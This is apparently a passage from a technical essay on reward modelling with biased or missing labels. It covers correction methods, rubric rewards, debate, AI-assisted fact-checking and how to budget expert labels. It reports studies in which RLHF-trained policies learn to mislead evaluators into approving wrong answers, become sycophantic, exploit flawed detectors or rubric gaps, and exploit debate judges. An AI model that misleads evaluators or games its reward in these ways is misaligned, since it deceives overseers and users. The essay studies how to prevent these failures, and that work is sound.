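ABC-Align did best in every row. In the bottom row, its accuracy was five points higher than with the recorded labels alone, even though the labeller agreed with the recorded preferences only half the time and so should have provided almost no information about them. Some of the gain in the other rows may therefore be a side effect, perhaps because the extra data reduces extreme scores. The recorded preferences are also not expert labels in the sense used here. The experiment shows that a few trusted labels can correct a biased AI labeller, but it did not test whether experts can correct biased human labellers this way.

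### Expert labels must cover the same inputs

The correction works only if the experts judge a random sample of inputs of the same kind as the rest. Shoham and colleagues rely on this assumption in their proof when they treat the bracket as averaging zero.

Suppose the company's only experts are pharmacists, so all the expert labels are on drug questions. Ordinary labellers choose the confident answer 80% of the time on drug questions and 65% across all topics, while the pharmacists choose it 10% of the time. The correction then gives 10% + (65% − 80%) = −5%, which is impossible. The bracketed term is meant to remove chance differences between two samples of the same kind of question, but here it contains a real difference between topics.

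Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, note that earlier versions of the method had no general way to handle such differences. They borrow a standard technique from missing-data statistics, which weights each labelled example by one over its probability of being labelled. As with importance weighting, this fails for legal questions if experts never see any. This remedy for biased labels therefore also requires overlap between the inputs that experts judge and those the reward model has to score.

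### Modelling the labellers' bias

Developers who already know which feature labellers overvalue can include the bias in the model of how they choose. BA-DPO does this for direct preference optimisation. If u is the score gap that the policy implies between the winner and the loser, the loss on a comparison by labeller k is

−log σ( u + θ_k · [δ(winner) − δ(loser)] ),

where δ marks the declared feature and θ_k is the labeller's bias towards it. The training step on each comparison is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. With u = 0 and θ = 1, this factor is 0.27 if the winner has the feature and the loser doesn't, 0.73 in the reverse case, and 0.5 if the responses match. The policy thus learns less from choices that the bias could explain and more from choices that go against it.

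Ferrara and colleagues tested the method with their simulated labellers, who favoured responses signed with certain names, and with real labellers, who favoured longer responses. The version in this table uses a single bias for all labellers, so it does not require a record of who gave which label. The first four rows show the probability that the policy signs with a favoured name, and the others show the average response length.

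| Measure and model size | Starting model | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded name, 0.5B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Black-coded name, 0.5B | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Woman-coded name, 8B | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Black-coded name, 8B | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Tokens per response, 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Tokens per response, 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

Across both versions of the method, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift in names that DPO caused, with no loss of quality according to a separate reward model. Some of the bias towards black-coded names remained in the smaller model because a third of the simulated labellers were biased in the opposite direction. Their votes partly cancelled the majority's, so the single bias parameter settled at 0.62 to 0.68, below the average planted bias of 1.13.

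With the real labellers, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. Nobody knows how much of the extra length was a fault, so this figure alone doesn't show how well the method worked. Ferrara and colleagues also measured how much better the policy's implied scores predicted held-out choices when the two responses differed in length than when they did not. For the 0.5B model, this gap was 13 percentage points with DPO and at most 2 with BA-DPO. R-DPO, an older method designed only for length, removed 77% of the extra tokens, but its gap was −4 points, which suggests that it overcorrected. However, the measure compares different pairs, and those that differ in length may be easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

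When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two name biases, the other stayed in the policy, and the declared one was only partly removed. Correcting a preference for a confident tone would also require a tone detector, which is harder to build than a word counter.

Developers also have to choose the final level of the feature, because they cannot tell from the votes alone whether a preference shared by all labellers is a bias or reflects a real advantage. In these experiments the policy stayed near the starting model's level because the bias parameter, which started at zero, absorbed most of the shared preference. This result depended on how fast the parameter learned. If each of m labellers has a separate bias parameter and there is no parameter for their shared average, the average bias moves m times more slowly, and more of the bias ends up in the policy. A developer can instead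 set a target, such as signing with each group of names half the time, but no such number exists for length or confidence. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the level from a small set of judgements by labellers known to be unbiased, but the method would then need expert labels after all.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for sycophancy that acts on the finished reward model. On prompts where the user has a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that keeps optimisation from making agreement more common is

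λ = max( 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) ),

where β is the KL penalty's weight, m₁ is the average of e^(r̂/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalised reward leads to the one closest to the policy that ordinary optimisation would produce.

In an earlier example, every agreeing response scored 1, while 5% of the corrections scored 5 and the rest scored 0. The formula gives a penalty of 0.68 when β = 10 but zero when β = 1, because the stronger optimisation at β = 1 already favours the high-scoring corrections. A penalty tuned for one strength of optimisation can therefore be wrong for another.

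Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test either version, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-n selection less sycophantic.

To apply the formula, developers must be able to tell whether the user's belief is false and whether a response endorses it. If they can't tell whether the belief is false, the penalty would also fall on responses that agree with users who are right. Endorsement is difficult to detect because a response can endorse a belief through what it mentions, without stating agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them. Even with a perfect detector,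 the penalty would only prevent sycophancy from increasing and would not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

A bias can't enter the reward if the reward model has no way to represent it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build such a restricted reward model from a rubric, a list of behaviours that a language model scores one by one. They derived 329 items from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, including overstating certainty and giving overly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores,

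r(x,y) = w₁ · s₁(x,y) + w₂ · s₂(x,y) + …

The researchers had the language model they were about to train rank responses, using the constitution as a guide, and fitted the initial weights to those rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed pool, and trained the model on those responses.

Sycophancy needs a special item because agreement may be sincere. The grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance changed. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, one of the three language models in the study, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. In an ordinary reward model this preference would be hidden among billions of parameters, but here the researchers could see the weight and reverse its sign.

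The effect was measured by having the trained models rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also narrowed for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because of grading errors. A large penalty can even favour the more sycophantic of two responses if the grader mistakenly gives it the lower sycophancy score.

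Another experiment tested whether a rubric keeps out a bias that nobody has noticed. The task was to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues reversed a growing share of the preferences that went against gender stereotypes. As this share grew, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as occupations. Policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for whether a response treats people differently by gender, but none for which gender it benefits, so the reward model could not easily learn to prefer the stereotyped choice.

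Developers can also fix the sign of each weight, so that a desirable behaviour never lowers the score and an undesirable one never raises it. This made little difference in the gender experiment, because the choice of items had already kept the bias out. In World B, where the biased feature is in the rubric, a sign constraint stops the reward from favouring the wrong answer, but it cannot supply information that the labels lack. Suppose the reward is not allowed to increase with confidence, and the developer has 3,000 labels on the familiar pair and 1,000 on the conflicting one. The best fit then gives confidence no credit and correctness 1.17 points, instead of the target 2.20. The correct answer again scores higher, but by too little. If the numbers of labels are reversed, the best fit gives correctness no credit either.

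A rubric also moves part of the labelling problem to the grader. An item for factual accuracy helps only if the grader can recognise errors, and a grader that overlooks them in confident text will reintroduce the same bias into the item's score. The rubric doesn't control behaviours it omits, and a policy may use them to raise its score. Gaebler and colleagues chose responses from a fixed pool, which limits a policy's search for such gaps, so their experiments don't show how the method would perform under reinforcement learning.

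### Exact checkers

A program that verifies answers removes the label error on the answers it checks. Frankel and colleagues used one when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths by reinforcement learning. The program compared answers with the known solutions on a small share of the prompts, and a cheaper, less reliable reward model scored the answers to all of them. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when the program checked 5% of the prompts, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. Training with the unbiased correction gave scores 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

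A checker also uses so little compute that it can run on the policy's latest answers at every training step. The trusted labels therefore stay current as the policy changes, whereas a fixed set of expert labels would go out of date. But a program that compares final answers doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear or a caveat is justified, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key.

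### Helping labellers judge better

For everything else, developers can try to make the labellers more accurate, for example with AI tools that look up facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Skilled raters had already established which sentences were accurate. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several crowdworkers 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

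On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was 60.5% accurate, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was 71.3% accurate. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to crowdworkers. On the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations clearly improved average accuracy over working unaided. When the AI's own verdict was right, this evidence raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the verdict was right, but made crowdworkers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

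Crowdworkers who defer to the same assistant make the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct. The evidence-only version seems to have avoided this problem. With it, the majority vote on the difficult sentences was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these verdicts with those of the AI raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

In a later round, the same pool of crowdworkers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. The original result (p = 0.023) was also the only clear improvement among nine versions, so it may be partly luck. A developer who gives labellers an assistant should keep testing it on sentences with known answers.

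An AI adviser that argues for one side can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after talking to a single AI adviser. When the adviser argued against their initial view, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people whose initial beliefs matched the scientific consensus, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Accuracy was higher when two AI systems debated the claim.

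In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and a person chose between them. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who defended the wrong statement in half of the sessions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

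Debate therefore helped people overcome a false belief, but it did not make them reliable labellers. The percentages imply about 92 participants in the debate condition, so 57.6% is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of several people's combined votes, weighted by their confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question with each other after the debate brought no further improvement.

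AI judges did not benefit consistently from reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models were still far more accurate than the human judges, so a developer who wants accurate labels on such topics might do better to ask a strong model directly.

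These experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. When developers train debaters on a judge's verdicts, the training rewards whatever persuades that judge, including a confident tone. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback. In another, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

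## How fixing one error can create the other, and where to spend expert labels

Fixing either error can create the other. When a developer fills a coverage gap with ordinary labels, the new data includes whatever mistakes the labellers make there. Throwing out unreliable labels opens a new coverage gap.

### Labelling outputs that people judge badly

When developers label a new kind of output, the reward model's scores for it move from an extrapolation towards r_lab. This helps only if the labellers' scores are closer to the target than the extrapolation was. In the earlier drug example, the confident wrong answer should score 2 points below the hedged correct one, but labellers put it 0.5 points above. Suppose a reward model trained on easier topics happens to put it 1 point below, which is the right ranking with an error of 1 point. Training on thousands of ordinary labels for drug questions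 then reverses the ranking and raises the error to 2.5 points, all of it systematic label error.

A policy's new outputs are especially likely to be hard for labellers to judge, because the reward model that gave them high scores learned from the approval of similar labellers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with paid evaluators. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The reward models for the passage task were trained on human judgements of either similar arguments or general chatbot answers. The reward for the programming task was based on only the two easiest tests for each problem,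 to simulate a hurried evaluator.

The table compares outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
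| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead in a comparison run, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers grew far less. On the passage questions, however, this run rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument for it. The arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, which accounts for some of the difference.

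In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the study. They reviewed its code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only this evidence for it. Commenters on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, mention truncated inputs as one possible fault and report that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

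If the training did cut off part of each passage, the policy often lacked the information to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding better. The evaluators' verdicts are still informative, because they don't depend on how the policy learned to write its answers. People with three minutes per question approved about two thirds of the wrong answers in the last column, so a developer who collected ordinary labels on these outputs would have gotten a lot of label error. The critique mainly weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces such outputs. Wen and colleagues also didn't train a new reward model on the verdicts, so they didn't test whether the evaluators' errors would carry over to one.

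### Discarding labels that people get wrong

A developer who knows that labellers are unreliable on drug questions could discard all their labels on that topic. But the policy will still answer drug questions, so the reward model has to extrapolate to them from other topics. Its score is right only if the recovery error, r̂ − r_lab, cancels the labellers' error, r_lab − r*, so the reward model must disagree with the labellers wherever they are wrong.

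Whether this works depends on easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on cases that people can label well and succeeding on cases that they can't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it by

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms measure accuracy on hard questions, but the model is trained on easy questions for the first, hard questions for the second and none for the third. If the accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy data adds 8 points and hard data adds 10, so easy data recovers 80% of the gap.

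On four datasets, ranging from primary school science to college-level science and maths, Hase and colleagues usually found 70–100% recovery. One of their methods closely resembles a reward model, since it adds a linear layer to a frozen language model, scores each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. They suggest that the language model already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining and that a few easy examples were enough to elicit it. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, it was 74% with examples from 8th-grade tests and 57% with 3rd-grade ones.

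They also tested when easy data with fewer label errors is more useful than hard data with more. When hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, easy data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The test varied only the share of wrong labels, and a consistent bias in the hard labels could do more damage at the same error rate.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on competition maths problems of levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions to harder problems, of levels 4 and 5. Weighting each sampled solution's vote by its score beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems.

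Reinforcement learning against these reward models helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In one run on problems of all difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of about seven problems out of roughly 260. In another setting, adding hard problems that only the reward model could score cut accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. A reward model that is good enough to rank a fixed set of solutions may therefore be too weak to train against.

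Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found weaker transfer. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Accuracy improved most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, where it was sometimes lower than before training.

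The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for language models, which correlates only weakly with difficulty for people. The hard questions in Hase and colleagues' tests probably included many that were easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues treat this as a reason to think that earlier work overestimated generalisation. But a developer who discards unreliable labels removes questions that people find hard, so difficulty for people is the relevant measure here. Kordi and colleagues' pessimistic result applies to questions that are hard for both people and models.

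Success on benchmarks may also depend on the absence of any misleading feature that is easier to detect than the truth. Questions that people judge well can resemble world A, the earlier example in which the correct answer was always the confident one. Training on such questions does not determine whether the reward model will judge hard questions by correctness or by the misleading feature.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk for methods that use only easy labels or no labels at all. Pairs of solutions to school maths problems were given an added statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation, a less salient feature, usually lowered it by less than 5 points.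 When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

One easy-to-hard method trained a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, using only comparisons of numbers. The classifier ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues warn that such methods can fail unnoticed in real use, because a developer who lacks correct labels on hard cases can't check the results. Discarding bad labels therefore reduces the need for expert labels in training, but some expert labels are still necessary for testing.

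Discarding hard examples can also waste information. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) trained a language model on solutions to either hard maths problems or easier subproblems. Training on the hard problems gave better results, by about 11 percentage points on one benchmark, even though 90% of their solutions had wrong final answers, compared with a 10% error rate for the subproblems. The severity of the mistakes mattered more than the share of wrong answers. When a different model wrote the solutions to the hard problems, again with about 90% wrong, accuracy was 12 points lower, which put it below subproblem training.

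This result probably doesn't carry over to preference labels. A solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, but a preference label records only which response won, so a wrong label has no correct part to keep.

Developers can sometimes keep the reliable part of an expert's judgement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines a few ordinary labels with many complementary labels, which rule out one option without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist might not be able to diagnose a patient but could still rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has K options, experts rule out one wrong option at random, and an AI system picks the ruled-out option with frequency q. The system's accuracy is then 1 − (K − 1)q, so with four options and q = 10% it is 70%. The formula fails if experts tend to rule out the most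 obviously wrong option, because the AI system would also avoid that option.

Another approach is to divide a hard task into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses several such proposals and says it is unclear whether they work for open-ended research tasks.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers who can neither trust cheap labels nor afford to discard them have to decide how many cheap and how many expert labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice on yes-or-no language tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A correct label cost 1 unit, and a label from a small language model cost 0.1. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

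| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, cheap labels worked best because a handful of correct labels was too few to train the model. With a large budget, cheap labels wasted money. In between, a mixture worked best. At a budget of 257 units, 90% of the labels were cheap, but they took only about half of the money.

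The point at which correct labels alone are best depends on the model. Larger models needed fewer examples, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on one benchmark with only ten. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on cases where the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. This sometimes helped when the budget was just large enough for a mixture. But it's a poor way to find systematic label error, because a model trained on consistently biased labels is confident about its mistakes.

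In these experiments, both kinds of label covered the same inputs, so the results concern how many good labels to buy, not which inputs to use them on.

### Where to spend: an invented budget

Suppose 60% of a policy's outputs are of kinds that the labels cover. The reward model misjudges 15% of these because of labeller mistakes. The other 40% are uncovered, and it misjudges 35% of them. The total error rate is

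0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 35% = 23%.

Ordinary labels in the gap cost 2,000 units and reduce the error there to 25%. Expert labels cost 10,000 units per region and reduce the error to 5% in any region the developer chooses.

| Purchase | Cost | Total error afterwards | Points gained per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels in the gap | 2,000 | 19% | 2.0 |
| Expert labels in the covered region | 10,000 | 17% | 0.6 |
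| Expert labels in the gap | 10,000 | 11% | 1.2 |
| After ordinary labels, experts in the covered region | 10,000 more | 13% | 0.6 |
| After ordinary labels, experts in the gap | 10,000 more | 11% | 0.8 |

Ordinary labels in the gap give the best return per unit. Suppose the 2,000 units buy enough of them for the reward model to match its labellers. The remaining 25% is then systematic label error, so buying more ordinary labels would not help. The gap is now covered, but its labels are worse than those in the region that was covered originally.

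Choosing the labels with the best return per unit spent does not always lead to the best plan. A developer with 10,000 units should go straight to expert labels in the gap and reach 11%. One who buys ordinary labels first and then the same expert labels also reaches 11%, but spends 12,000 units. Ordinary labels are the right choice for a developer who can't afford expert ones, which matches Mallen and Belrose's experiments, where cheap labels were most useful when money was short.

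The gain from any purchase is

share of outputs × (error before − error after) / cost.

This suggests, as a rule of thumb, buying ordinary labels where coverage is missing and the labellers are more accurate than the reward model's guesses. Once those labels stop helping, or from the start if the budget covers experts, expert labels should go to the region where they would remove the most error per unit of cost, weighted by how often the policy produces such outputs. In the example, that region is the gap, even after the ordinary labels. If the ordinary labels had reduced the error there to below 20%, the next expert labels should have gone to the covered region.

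The first condition in the rule is easy to overlook. If ordinary labellers misjudge 45% of outputs in the gap, their labels raise the total error from 23% to 27%, and the developer pays 2,000 units for a worse reward model. The developer can detect this before paying for the full set by using a small expert sample in the three-way comparison described earlier.

### When the rule fails

The share of each kind of output changes during training. If optimisation raises the share of outputs in the coverage gap from 40% to 70%, the total error rises from 23% to 29% even if the reward model stays the same. Developers may need expert labels for a rare kind of output before a common one if the reward model overrates the rare kind so much that the policy will soon produce it often. They can estimate the future shares by partly optimising the policy and sampling from it before they assign the labels.

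The rule also counts every misjudged output equally. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a clumsy poem, so developers should weight errors by their consequences.

Existing ordinary labels can lower the cost of expert correction. The covered region already has many of them, and methods such as ABC-Align use a few expert labels to correct many cheap ones. If this halves the cost of fixing the covered region to 5,000 units, the return there doubles to 1.2 points per 1,000 units, the same as for expert labels in the gap. Buying ordinary labels for the gap first would then not be wasteful, because a few expert labels could correct them in the same way.

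Expert labels in one region can also improve scores in the other. Suppose expert labels in the covered region achieve a share t of the improvement possible in the gap. Labelling the covered region then gains 6 + 12t points, while labelling the gap gains 12, so the covered region is the better choice if t is above one half. Hase and colleagues' figures of 70–100% are above that threshold, but their baseline was an untrained model on exam-style questions, so a developer can't assume the same figure for a reward model under optimisation.

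Transfer can also run from the gap to the covered region. If the same share t carries over, putting expert labels in the gap gains 12 + 6t points and stays ahead for any t below 1. But this transfer has to overcome the biased labels already in the covered region, whereas the gap has no labels to contradict what the reward model learned elsewhere. Developers can remove that obstacle by replacing or discarding the biased labels.

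### The objection that optimisation mixes the two errors

A critic could argue that the distinction between missing coverage and systematic label error has no practical use. The policy exploits any overrated output, whatever the cause. As training continues, the policy produces new kinds of output, developers label them, and one kind of error turns into the other. By the end, both kinds have contributed to most mistakes, and a user who receives a wrong answer doesn't care what caused it.

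Classifying an error as missing coverage or systematic label error is only temporary. An output that was uncovered last month may have thousands of labels now, so developers have to repeat the diagnosis on the current policy's outputs. The distinction makes little difference when good labels are easy to get. If a program can check every answer exactly, developers should run it on both covered and uncovered outputs, and they don't need to work out which error it removes.

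But the objection confuses where an error came from with how much the next purchase of labels will reduce it. In the budget example, ordinary labels lower the gap's error rate by 10 percentage points the first time and by nothing the second time. The policy, the outputs and the labellers can all be the same both times, and a developer who tracks only the total error cannot predict the difference. Predicting it is more useful when the two kinds of error are mixed, because an early improvement from ordinary labels can then be misleading.

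The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment also matters in practice, because the remedy depends on what caused the policy's persuasive wrong answers. Optimisation would have exploited either truncated inputs or evaluators' weaknesses. If truncated inputs were the cause, the remedy is to repair the code. That repair would not help an evaluator who has three minutes to check an argument about a long passage, so if evaluators' weaknesses were the cause, developers need better-informed evaluators or more time for each judgement.
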